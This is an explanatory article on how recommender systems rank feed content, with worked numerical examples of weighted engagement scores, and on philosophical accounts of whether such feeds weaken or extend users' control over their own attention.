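# Recommender systems and users' control over their own attention

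## How a recommender decides what a user sees

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user from a pool too large to look through. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products, news articles or other people's accounts. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and they also choose the next song on a streaming service and the order of goods in an online shop. Most people look only at what is near the top of the screen, so the ordering considerably influences what they attend to. People disagree about whether this gives users less control over their own attention, or more because the software filters out so much that would waste it. Part of the dispute is about how recommenders work, and some complaints about "the algorithm" are actually about a button or a business model rather than the recommender itself.

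Early recommenders relied on people's stated opinions. Netflix used its customers' star ratings, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, but few people would rate everything they watched or read. Designers turned to things that people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories from each reader's click history. The industry uses the word "engagement" for such recorded behaviour towards an item, such as watching, clicking, liking or replying. Engagement data is far more plentiful than ratings, but a click, unlike a rating, may not express a judgement of the item.

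### From millions of items to one screen

A large platform's pool can contain billions of items, and making a careful prediction for each would take too long. The software therefore works in stages, using slower and more exact methods as the pool shrinks. According to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academics and people with industry experience, the platform usually removes items that break its rules, retrieves candidates, ranks them by a score, and then adjusts the ranked list.

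Retrieval is quick and rough. X's documentation for its For You feed (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts. One is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search through everybody else's posts, in which one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for each post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked authors and posts with muted words. At Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, *Weight Coding* (2026) describes retrieval from an index of more than 50 million Pins. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 2,000 candidates per request reach the home feed's ranking model. The model never scores an item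 that misses this cut, even if the user would have liked it.

After scoring items, a recommender re-ranks them. X's model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so five good posts by one author could all land at the top. A later step therefore lowers the scores of an author's additional posts. According to *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), re-ranking at Google Discover, the news and article feed on Android phones, spreads out the topics, removes duplicates and applies business rules.

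As the user scrolls, the platform logs their reactions and uses the logs to train the next version of its prediction model. The logs cover only items the system showed, so they contain little evidence of how the user would have reacted to items it ranked low. To partly fill this gap, Zhou and colleagues at Pinterest randomized some of the system's ranking settings on up to 1.25% of home-feed requests and recorded the results.

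### The score

The ranking stage usually comes down to a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write it as

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i)$$

where $u$ is the user and $i$ the item. Each $f_k$ is a signal, typically the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that action counts. X's model predicts fifteen actions. Among them are liking, replying, sharing and lingering on a post, and also blocking the author or reporting the post, which carry negative weights and push it down.

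Suppose a recommender is choosing which of three items to put at the top of someone's feed: a friend's post about a new job, a forty-minute history video, or a thirty-second clip of a stranger being provocative. It gives a click a weight of 1, a like 2 and a reply 10. All the numbers here are invented.

| Item | Chance of a click | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
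| Provocative clip | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.50 |
| Friend's post | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 + 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.40 |
| History video | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.23 |

The clip ranks first, and more than half of its score comes from the chance of a reply. That reply may well be angry, but it counts the same as a warm one. If the platform cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 5, the friend's post ranks first, by 1.15 to 1.10, even though the user's habits haven't changed.

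The history video has the lowest probability in every column, so it ranks last under any set of positive weights on these three actions. It can rise only if the formula counts something else. Suppose the platform also predicts whether the user would call each item worth their time, with probabilities of 0.2 for the clip, 0.6 for the friend's post and 0.9 for the video, and gives that prediction a weight of 2. The totals become 1.90 for the clip, 2.60 for the post and 2.03 for the video, so the clip drops to last place. The formula could include a request typed by the user in the same way.

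### What the platforms count

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote up a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They report that the core of the ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Besides engagement, platforms use quality scores (such as how likely a post is to be spam), surveys about single items, and user controls, meaning any setting, button or request that lets a user change what the system recommends.

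Five of the seven platforms already used item surveys. Only a small fraction of users see a survey question, so a model has to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a weak correlation, about 0.2, between its predictions and real answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre that convened the *Better Feeds* group, found in its own review that the use of surveys for recommendation was "far from pervasive".

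Moehring and colleagues place engagement signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative. Resharing a link without opening it is near the impulsive end, while bookmarking an article or writing a long comment is near the deliberative end, though they concede that a long comment can be an impulsive rant. The choice of signals has consequences. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well, and it reported fewer clicks at first but more people coming back in the long run.

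People who have worked in and studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that it is inaccurate to describe these systems only in terms of engagement. They are right about the full ranking formula, at least for several big companies. Their objection fits X less well, since X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

### Who sets the weights

In most cases, employees set the weights. *ReAlign* (2026), which describes a re-ranking system, calls each $w_k$ a "manually specified business importance weight". According to Zhou and colleagues, engineers study old data, propose weights and run A/B tests, and managers then choose among the results. In an A/B test, the company splits users at random, gives each group a different version and compares what the groups do. The whole process often takes weeks to months.

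Usually no single setting does best on every measure. Zhou and colleagues tested three policies for two weeks, each on 1% of Pinterest's home-feed traffic. The policy that favoured saves most raised them by 2.26% but lowered views of related Pins by 0.21%. Another raised saves by only 0.66%, but it also raised related views by 0.30% and sessions with at least one key positive action by 0.13%. Someone has to decide which result the company prefers. Companies test new ranking models in the same way. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tried one for seven days on 5% of traffic. *UniFormer* (2026) reports the results, which are all measures of user behaviour, namely app stay time, watch time, video views, likes, comments and saves.

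The length of a test can determine whether a ranking change appears to raise or lower engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks. They also describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms, such as the penalty for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had more than recovered by three months. In both cases, a company relying on the early results would have chosen the ranking that led to less engagement later.

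Outsiders seldom see the weights a recommender gives to likes, replies and other actions. Twitter, now X, revealed some of them in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a reading of the company's documentation in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. X's January 2026 release included the formula but not the values of the weights, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted.

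Software is now taking over some of the tuning. At Google Discover, agents built on the Gemini language model propose weights and prepare the A/B tests, and a person reviews each test before it starts. Pinterest's newer system sets two of the weights for each request to the values it predicts will bring the most engagement. People still choose the measures of success. Users take part through their behaviour, which the tests record.

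### Why time spent is worth money

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. He concluded that an information system in an organisation reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A recommender fits that description rather well, as it goes through millions of items and shows the user a few dozen.

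A recommender saves users' attention by filtering items for them, but a platform funded by advertising earns more when they spend more time on it. Users who stay longer see more of the ads placed between items, and they give the platform more data for targeting ads. Moehring and colleagues point to another incentive inside the company, where product teams earn rewards for short-term gains in usage.

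Even so, platforms don't pursue every extra minute of use today. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that they rank by engagement because it brings people back, and the Facebook and YouTube experiments show why a company might give up some clicks to keep users returning. But retention is still a measure of behaviour, so someone who opens an app every day and wishes they didn't counts as a success.

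### Ranking and the interface around it

Ranking determines which items a user sees and in what order, while the interface determines how they appear and what the user must do to stop them. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, infinite scroll keeps loading items so the page never ends, notifications prompt people to return, and defaults determine what happens when the user chooses nothing. Ranking and interface can vary independently. For example, a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first and predicts nothing about the user, can scroll without end, and an engagement-ranked feed could stop after twenty items.

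Default settings can strongly affect what users see, even when the ranking formula doesn't change. In a 2021 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, Meta found that 0.72% of people chose to hide the like counts on posts when hiding was optional. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

Ranking and interface are hard to separate in use, partly because recommenders also choose which videos autoplay and which notifications platforms send. They also influence each other. In the example above, the clip has an even chance of a click, but autoplay starts it regardless, and the log may record a few seconds of half-attentive viewing as interest. An experiment that replaces the ranking but keeps the interface can therefore miss much of what people mean when they say that an app holds them, and removing the whole app cannot show whether the ranking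 or the interface was responsible.

### Three kinds of preference

Suppose the user with the three items watches the clip, then several more like it, for twenty minutes. That is evidence of a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices or behaviour suggest they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) says that social media ranking typically optimises revealed preferences. If a survey box then appears and the user asks for more history videos, that is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. Carroll and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a person might want thoughtful long history videos without having watched any before.

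A reflective preference is what a person wants after considering their goals and how they wish to use their attention. It may match neither the clips nor the survey answer. After some thought, the user might decide that they want history on weekends and news of their friends and a few silly clips on work nights, and that they asked for history partly because it sounded better. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea called considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

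A platform can log users' behaviour and collect their survey answers, but it has no record of what they would conclude after careful reflection. A recommender designed to serve users' reflective preferences therefore has to use a proxy, and behaviour and survey answers are both possible proxies.

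## What it means to control one's own attention

Attentional agency is the ability to direct one's attention deliberately and for one's own reasons, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. Even if a recommender guessed a person's reflective preferences perfectly, the person might not control their own attention. Similarly, parents often choose good programmes for a small child who controls very little.

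Suppose Nina opens an app to answer a friend's message, and a video is already playing. She watches it, swipes to the next one, and puts the phone down an hour later without having replied. Nobody forced her to watch, and she could have swiped past any of the videos. Did she lose control of her attention, and if so, when?

### Wanting to want

The best-known answer comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People have first-order desires to do things, such as watch another video, and second-order desires about their own desires. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, retells Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel the craving in order to understand it, but has no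 wish to take the drug. Frankfurt cared more about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act. A 2019 handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example about attention: "I want to want to concentrate on my work."

Frankfurt, as quoted in Pomona College course notes, says that a person exercises freedom of the will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". The unwilling addict fails to do this. He wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and he takes it even though he wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt's "wanton" also has desires, but doesn't care which one he acts on.

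Nina could resemble either the unwilling addict or the wanton. If she kept wishing, as she swiped, that her desire to answer Sam would prevail, she resembles the addict. The American Philosophical Association blog post *Undermining Autonomy One Swipe at a Time* (2024) describes phone users as people who want to use their phones less but can't quit, and so have given up some of their autonomy. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) applies Frankfurt differently. It argues that recommenders may leave users no room to form second-order desires, because they rely on a "voyeuristic mode" of engagement instead of active wanting. On this account, Nina was closer to a wanton for the hour. The two complaints need different evidence, since regret would support the first, but someone who never considered which desires she wanted to have may have no regret to report.

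A third possibility is that Nina is happy to be someone who watches for an hour, but couldn't have stopped if she had wanted to. Frankfurt discussed a similar case, the willing addict. He argued that the addict takes the drug of his own free will, but that his will is not free, since he would have taken it whatever he wanted. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) consider it a drawback of Frankfurt's approach that an addict can count as autonomous.

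In a similar theory, set out in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin treated autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and then accept them or try to change them. Dworkin thought that one could judge this only over long stretches of a life, so a single evening would show little about Nina's autonomy. It would show more if, after a month of such evenings, she could think about them and change her habits if she wanted to.

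Neither philosopher restricts what a person may decide, so if Nina endorses watching videos, her endorsement counts. This neutrality invites the objection that her second-order desires may not be her own either. Sahebi and Formosa (2022) point out in *Social Media and its Negative Impacts on Autonomy* that an oppressive upbringing can produce a person's second-order desires and shape the habits of reasoning they would use to examine them. Nina may approve of her viewing because all her friends watch for hours, or disapprove because she grew up in a household that treated rest as laziness. Frankfurt's theory takes her second-order desire as the standard in both cases.

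She may also have conflicting second-order desires, such as wanting to be someone who answers friends promptly and also someone who can waste an evening without guilt. Frankfurt thought that severe conflict of this kind leaves a person a "helpless bystander to the forces that move him". Levine quotes this phrase in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* but finds it strong, and prefers to read the theory as a matter of degree, so that people are freer the better their desires at different levels fit together. This reading seems more useful for phone use, where mild conflict is probably normal.

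In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) wrote that people are not satisfied to think their actions are "driven by transient and opaque impulses or by mindless decisions". They need to direct themselves, he said, "or at any rate to believe" that they do. A feed that made users believe they were directing themselves when they were not would satisfy only the need to believe it.

### Many small decisions

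Nina made perhaps a hundred decisions during the hour, since every swipe was one. The Finnish philosopher Kaisa Kärki built an account around this feature of phone use. Kärki, in *Autonomy of attention*, separates three things:

- Agency of attention is a person's non-automatic decision-making about what they are paying attention to now. (This is a weaker notion than attentional agency as defined above.)
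- Autonomy of attention requires that second-order desires effectively interfere with those decisions.
- Freedom of attention is the possibility of holding or switching focus without getting stuck on something against one's will, and without forced or manipulated distraction.

The first requires people to ask what they are paying attention to, and the second requires them to ask what would be important for them to pay attention to. Kärki's "inordinate smartphone user" has agency without autonomy, in that she decides what to click, in pursuit of unpredictable rewards, but never considers whether the clicking fits her values. This describes Nina rather well. An automatic process took over for a moment when the first video caught her eye, and after that she was deciding again, but only about the next video.

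People can be absorbed in something without losing their autonomy. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that someone who cannot stop their own mental activity is not autonomous in any interesting sense, but Kärki thinks this standard is too strict. When people set out to brainstorm or let their minds wander, they lose the power to stop for a while, and this lapse can be part of an autonomous life if they decided to let it happen. If Nina had sat down meaning to watch videos for an hour, rather than to write to Sam, she could have lost herself in them completely without any loss of autonomy.

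Freedom of attention depends more on surroundings than autonomy does. In Kärki's example, a person who works in a jail amid constant disruption may be fully autonomous and still have little freedom to concentrate. An interruption can also increase this freedom, as when a noise outside rouses someone from brooding. A second message from Sam after ten minutes might have helped Nina in the same way, although it would technically have been a distraction.

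Kärki admits that nobody could be perfectly autonomous in this sense, because a person who checked every shift of attention against their values would hardly get anything done. Autonomy of attention therefore comes in degrees, and much of it depends on preparation. Kärki uses the term "attention capital" for a person's understanding of how attention works, their appreciation of tasks that need sustained attention, and the skills and surroundings that support such tasks. Someone with enough attention capital might get rid of the smartphone before starting work.

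If autonomy consists in second-order desires interfering with decisions, it is unclear whether a person whose habits already suit their values is autonomous or just lucky, since those desires have nothing to interfere with. Kärki also struggles with what she calls deep oppression, where someone follows a friend's example and revises her values until they permit excessive phone use. She thinks something has gone wrong in such a case and other people's moral reactions help to reveal it. Yet she also wants autonomy to include sovereignty, the philosopher David Enoch's term for having the last word on a matter. If Nina thinks her evenings are fine and her sister is appalled, Kärki's account gives both of them some authority but provides no rule for choosing between their views.

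### Stopping for a good reason

Lazar and colleagues define attentional agency as "the deliberate, reasons-responsive allocation of attention". The idea of responding to reasons comes from work on free will. Bonicalzi and colleagues use a version from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people act autonomously when they understand the relevant reasons for and against an action and can control what they do accordingly.

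The more modest the reasons that would have made Nina stop, the more control she had. She would surely have put the phone down for a smoke alarm, but that takes very little control. Stopping because Sam had written that he was waiting outside would show more, and stopping merely because it was eleven o'clock and she had to be up at six would show more still. She loses control as her phone use becomes less responsive to reasons she would ordinarily act on.

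This test and Frankfurt's can give different results. Suppose Nina fully approves of her evening videos but becomes so engrossed that she would miss a call from the hospital. Her desires don't conflict, but she responds poorly to reasons. Now suppose she despises the habit but would drop the phone at once if anybody needed her. On Frankfurt's theory, the fault lies in the second case, while on the reasons-responsive account there is a larger fault in the first.

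Lazar and colleagues claim that recommenders make this kind of agency harder to exercise and therefore less frequent, not that they abolish it. When a recommender ranks content based on quick, automatic reactions, users can keep consuming with little deliberation. To correct the ranking, they need either long use or imprecise tools such as muting a keyword.

A design can arguably demand too much agency. In a feed with no ranking, users have to find and prioritise everything themselves, which becomes unmanageable as they follow more accounts. Making more deliberate choices doesn't necessarily give them more control, because choosing uses up attention.

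One difficulty is that hardly any attention is deliberate. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn against an idealised picture of autonomy, citing research in which surroundings and automatic processes drive even behaviour that seems rational. Absorption is a related problem, because a reader deep in a good novel may not hear the kettle, yet few people would call that a loss of agency. A defender of the test could reply that it applies to the decision to start reading and to the moments when the reader looks up, so what matters is how often those moments come. On this view, Nina's feed would be worse than the novel only if it gave her fewer such moments, or if she responded to fewer reasons during them.

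What counts as a reason is also disputed. Bonicalzi and colleagues explain that accounts of this type avoid counting the willing addict as in control by requiring some check from outside the person. Suppose Nina finds silly videos worth an hour of her time. Either her own judgment is enough, which moves the account back towards Frankfurt's, or other people get to judge how she spends her evenings.

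### A skill that needs practice

Lazar and another philosopher, Nick Schuster, have also worked on an account of attention as a moral skill. They start from the claim that people owe each other attention. A babysitter who stares at a phone all evening is negligent even if the child sleeps the whole time. Schuster and Lazar judge attention by what a person attends to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. Someone who watches over a child only out of fear of a lawsuit attends to the right thing for a poor reason.

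Some writers call control of one's own attention a skill because it has standards of success, develops through practice, and is shaped by the tools people use. They compare it to the way a bicycle mechanic learns to see a worn gear where a novice sees only metal. Similarly, friends who live far apart learn to read each other's moods from the tone and frequency of messages, and have less need to notice facial expressions.

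Suppose that Sam has been low since a divorce and that his message hinted at it. Then Nina failed him in that hour, however much she enjoyed it. Schuster and Lazar would still find something lacking if the feed had put Sam's news at the top and she had read every word, but she thought of him only when the feed showed him to her. Her attention would then depend on the ranking and not on her concern for him, whereas a good friend would notice that Sam had gone quiet.

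Schuster and Lazar make three arguments against current recommenders. First, engagement ranking steers people towards whatever they react to, which deserves their attention only by coincidence. Second, people who hand a task to a machine practise it less and supervise the machine less carefully. Schuster and Lazar cite drivers of partly automated cars, who stop watching the road closely enough to step in when the car makes a mistake, and expect the same complacency in people whose feeds choose well enough to keep them interested. Third, moralised posts draw strong reactions, so a system that optimises for engagement will exploit the same sensitivity that the skill of controlling one's attention depends on. They hope that assistants built on language models could support this skill instead.

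Much of the argument depends on the middle step, which has the least direct support. Schuster and Lazar concede that their evidence is indirect, partly, they say, because platforms give outside researchers so little access. The analogy with driving may also be loose. A person who buys an automatic car might never use a manual gearbox again, but a person who lets a feed choose their videos still practises attention at work, at dinner and on the phone to a friend. Deskilling is most plausible for people who conduct most of their friendships through a feed.

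The account also measures how well people use their attention, which is different from how well they control it. Someone who carefully sets aside an evening to spy on a former partner directs their attention very effectively but uses it badly. The account does raise the possibility that people lose control through disuse, so a feed that is harmless on any given evening could still do harm over ten years.

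### Competence and manipulation

Sahebi and Formosa consider the people and companies around the individual as well as the individual. They hold that autonomy requires certain competences, authentic ends, control over key aspects of one's life, and freedom from manipulation, coercion and control by others. The competences include critical reflection, the ability to imagine alternatives, self-respect, self-love and self-esteem. The last three matter because people who don't think they are entitled to set their own ends are unlikely to do so. An end is authentic, roughly, if the person would endorse it on critical reflection, or would acknowledge it and take responsibility for it.

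On this view, social media can disrespect a person's autonomy, interfere with its exercise, or damage the competences behind it. These harms can occur separately. During Nina's hour, the infinite scroll may have interfered with a single choice without damaging her abilities. If many such evenings convince her that she has no willpower, they also damage her self-respect. Sahebi and Formosa distinguish episodic autonomy, which concerns one action or situation, from global autonomy, which concerns a person's ability to carry out their plans for life. They regard addictive use as the clearest threat to global autonomy.

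Sahebi and Formosa judge whether an end is authentic by asking whether the user would still endorse it after learning how they acquired it. The philosopher John Christman proposed a similar test for values in general. Sahebi and Formosa give the example of a young woman who takes an ideal of beauty from her feed and then sees advertisements for cosmetics that promise to help her meet it. They think she would disown the ideal if she understood the marketing and the algorithms behind it. She might, but most people pick up their tastes from sources they never chose, such as an older brother's record collection, and keep them after learning where they came from. The test gives a clear result only if we can predict what people would think after an explanation they have never had.

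Their idea of manipulation comes from the legal and philosophical scholars Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define it as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. It concerns how someone came to act, so it can occur even when the person would have done the same thing anyway. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when software curates a feed. In Nina's case, a model correctly predicted that she would watch the next video, and nobody at the company intended her to ignore Sam.

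Sahebi and Formosa allow for unintentional control, which avoids Graff's objection. But because they don't require intention, they need another way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence, and it is unclear what counts as "hidden". They describe as manipulation a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed messages about voting to some of its 61 million participants, because users weren't aware of the influence. Users could see the messages, but not the experiment or the size of its effect. If that is enough to make an influence covert, a great deal of ordinary advertising and design is manipulative. Nina knows that the app is built to keep her watching, but not how it picks each video, so whether the platform manipulated her depends on which of these facts matters more.

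### Measuring pull and push

Unlike the accounts above, *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) proposes a number that a regulator could ask a platform to report. It describes three parties: a user with limited attention, a platform that ranks items, and an "advocate", such as an advertiser or influencer, who wants to affect what the user sees. Pull measures how well the platform serves the user, and push measures how well it serves the advocate.

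The value of an ordered list to the user is

$$U = \sum_n \delta_n \, u(\text{item}_n)$$

where $u$ is the value of an item to the user, which is never negative, and $\delta_n$ is a weight for position $n$ that stays level or falls as one goes down the list. A common choice is $\delta_n = 1/\log_2(n+1)$, which gives weights of 1, 0.631 and 0.5 to the first three positions. The advocate's value $V$ has the same form, with the advocate's own valuation $v$ in place of $u$. The platform chooses the order that maximises the expected value of $\lambda U + (1-\lambda)V$, given what it knows about the user. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the user's interests. Then

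$$\text{Pull} = \frac{U_\lambda}{U_1}, \qquad \text{Push} = \frac{V_\lambda}{V_0}$$

Here $U_\lambda$ is the expected value to the user of the order the platform actually chooses, and $U_1$ is the value of the order it would choose if it cared only about the user. $V_0$ is the most value the platform could deliver to the advocate.

Suppose Nina's list has three items: a post by Sam worth 6 to her, a history video worth 4, and a sponsored clip worth nothing. The sponsor values her seeing the clip at 6 and doesn't care whether she sees the other two.

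| Order shown | Value to Nina ($U$) | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, video, clip | 6 + 2.52 + 0 = 8.52 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Post, clip, video | 6 + 0 + 2 = 8.00 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Clip, post, video | 0 + 3.79 + 2 = 5.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Moving the unwanted clip from the bottom to the top cuts pull from 1 to 5.79/8.52, or 0.68. In this model, the clip harms Nina only indirectly, by pushing the post and the video into positions where she gives them less attention. With these values, the platform puts the clip last if $\lambda$ is above 0.6, in the middle if $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and first if $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

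Push need not make the user worse off. If Nina and the sponsor valued the same items equally, the same order would be best for both, and pull and push would each be 1. By this measure, then, influence is harmless whenever it leads to the list the user would have wanted. Sahebi and Formosa would disagree, because they object to hidden influence even when it doesn't change what the person does.

The larger difficulty is that platforms infer $u$ from behaviour. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the weaknesses of revealed preference as well as its strengths. If the platform concludes from Nina's hour of viewing that the clip is worth 8 to her, it will calculate that the best order for her is the clip, then the post, then the video. That order previously had a pull of 0.68 and now has a pull of 1, though nothing on the screen has changed. If Nina was watching against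 her own second-order desires, the perfect score reflects her loss of control rather than how well the feed serves her.

Pull also compares a platform only with what it could do given its present knowledge and technology. A platform that has never learned that Nina likes history can score 1 without showing her any history. Because $u$ is never negative, adding an item to the end of a list cannot reduce $U$. An evening that ran fifty minutes longer than Nina wanted therefore cannot count against the platform, even if every value in the formula is correct.

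## Two views of what feeds do to that control

Many critics hold that feeds ranked by engagement weaken people's control over their attention. Defenders hold that recommenders extend that control by sorting through far more than anyone could alone. Or, they say, recommenders at least leave control with users, who decide whom to follow and when to stop. Nina's lost hour is consistent with both views. Critics would point to the video already playing when she opened the app, and defenders would point to the hundred swipes she made afterwards.

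### Goals that no user has

James Williams worked as a strategist at Google before he studied philosophy at Oxford. In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams (2018) recalls noticing that he had more technology in his life than ever and found it harder than ever to do what he wanted. He compares information technology to a GPS. If a new GPS took a driver to the right place on the first trip, several streets away on the second, and to the wrong side of town on the third, the driver would return it. Williams thinks people tolerate the same fault every day in the systems that guide them through information.

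He sees evidence of this fault in how companies measure success. People want to do things like learn the piano or spend more time with their families, but the dashboards he saw in the industry tracked views, clicks and time on site. He calls these metrics "petty, subhuman goals" because nobody wakes up hoping to spend as long as possible on social media.

Williams traces these measures to advertising. Advertisers could hardly tell which newspaper advertisements worked. The web let them measure what each person clicked and viewed, and websites began using the same analytics software to manage everything else, so measures designed for advertisements became measures of success for the whole product. Competition then pushed designers to exploit people's impulses, in what Williams's friend Tristan Harris calls a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". One technique, also used in slot machines,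 is the variable reward. People repeat an action more often when its reward is unpredictable, which helps explain why they keep refreshing a feed.

The mismatch of goals doesn't by itself show that users are worse off. A bakery's customers aren't trying to raise its revenue, yet the bakery's pursuit of revenue mostly gets them the bread they want. A platform that tries to increase watch time could serve its viewers equally well if they watched longer only when they valued what they saw. Williams therefore needs the further claim that what holds people's attention often differs from what they want for themselves.

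He supports it with an account of self-regulation. Religion and custom used to set many limits on people's behaviour, he argues, and as these weakened, individuals had to set more limits for themselves. Feeds make this harder by offering endless small rewards. He suggests that the burden may be heaviest for poor people, who already face more difficult trade-offs every day. He also compares the problem to the video game Tetris, in which the supply of blocks is infinite but players lose because the blocks fall too fast to handle. On this view, the danger of abundant information is that people lose control of their attention rather than run out of it.

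Williams's own experience with Tetris complicates his case. At school, he loaded the game onto his graphing calculator, found himself opening it in class without having decided to, and failed a calculus test. The calculator had no recommender, no advertisers and no data about him. So a person can lose control to something that is merely fun and close at hand, and it is unclear from this example how much a recommender adds. Williams would probably answer that a feed, unlike the calculator, can learn what keeps each user there and adapt to it.

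### From a lost hour to a lost goal

Williams distinguishes three kinds of attention, which he calls lights, as a way to think about the problem rather than as a scientific claim. The "spotlight" is the ability to do what one is trying to do now. Nina lost it when a video kept her from answering Sam. The "starlight" is the ability to live by one's larger goals and values. Nina, who thinks of herself as a loyal friend, would lose it if she gradually became someone who seldom writes back. Williams noticed something similar in himself when he began to care more about collecting likes than about his friendships.

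The "daylight" consists of capacities such as reflection and reasoning, which people need to have considered goals. Borrowing Frankfurt's language, Williams says that these capacities let people "want what we want to want". If Nina lost them, she could no longer judge whether her evenings were going well. Democratic authority rests on the will of the people, so Williams concludes that defending attention comes before every other political struggle.

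The most serious of these losses, a decline in people's capacity to reflect, is also the hardest to demonstrate. It would take years to appear and could have many causes, whereas anyone can observe a notification interrupting a task. Much of what Williams describes, including notifications and endless feeds, is also part of the interface and would remain if platforms changed only the ranking.

Williams declines to weigh these harms against the technology's benefits. He argues that doing so would concede that it is acceptable for a product to work against its users as long as it also gives them something. His refusal is reasonable if the product does work against its users. But his opponents dispute that, and it is hard to tell whether a feed works against someone without asking what they get from it.

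### A higher price for deliberate attention

Lazar and colleagues claim only that recommenders make attentional agency "more costly and so less frequent". Nina can still fill her feed with history videos by searching for them, watching several to the end and skipping the silly clips for a week. But she won't know which of these steps had any effect, and on most evenings she won't bother with them.

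Lazar and colleagues also explain why competition between platforms may not reduce what users give up. A conventional recommender learns from the behaviour of many users, so the largest platform has the best data, makes better recommendations and attracts still more users. An independent ranking service, known as middleware, could in principle sit between the platform and the user, but they report that its adoption has largely stalled because platforms keep the behavioural data to themselves.

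People value some things that they never express through choices a platform could record. A person may want public debate to support democracy, for example, but no click expresses that wish. Lazar and colleagues add that beliefs about algorithms can themselves do damage. People who think that a feed directs their opponents' attention may blame sincere disagreement on manipulation.

The claim that feeds make deliberate attention take more effort is easier to defend than Williams's, because it can be true even if no one is addicted or unable to leave. But it depends on what feeds are compared with. Deliberate attention may well take less effort now than it would with no recommender, since anyone can find a lecture on medieval trade in seconds. Lazar and colleagues instead have in mind a recommender that took instructions in plain language, and deliberate attention takes more effort now than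 it would with one. They concede that the evidence on whether recommenders cause the wider troubles of online debate is mixed.

### A right to attention

Other arguments appeal to rights, which an interference can violate even if it leaves a person no worse off. The legal writer Jasper Tran argued in 2015 for a right to be free from distraction. In 2021 Anuj Puri defended a narrower right to "attentional privacy", which would protect people from hypernudges and supernormal stimuli. A hypernudge is a prompt that a company tailors to an individual using data about them. A supernormal stimulus exaggerates something humans evolved to respond to, as sweets exaggerate the sweetness of fruit. Puri thinks governments have a duty to develop safeguards against both.

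*The Attention Economy and The Right to Attention* (Fortney, 2025) sets out and extends an argument by the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski, who derives a right to attention from the more familiar right against significant interference with one's body without consent. The reasons for the bodily right, such as a person's sovereignty over themselves, also apply to the mind, so brainwashing someone is wrong for much the same reason as sticking a needle in them without permission. Attention is central to perceiving, remembering, deciding and most other things that minds do, so a right that protects the mind must also protect attention.

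Fortney illustrates the last step with an experiment in which people watched a video and counted the passes made by one of two teams. Many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene and stop to beat their chest. If attention determines this much of what people see, whoever controls it has considerable power over their minds.

Chomanski's argument yields a right to direct one's attention as one pleases and a right to be free from distractions that others impose. An eye-catching headline on a newsstand is too trivial to violate these rights. Other people's rights can override them, so a train passenger who can see a neighbour's medical records should look away. People can also waive them. Fortney imagines a user who knows that a free app will show a few thirty-second advertisements every half hour and is happy with the exchange. The advertisements don't violate this user's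 rights. But if the app also keeps showing outrageous posts, and the user broods on them and ends up far more distracted than planned, the app does violate the user's rights.

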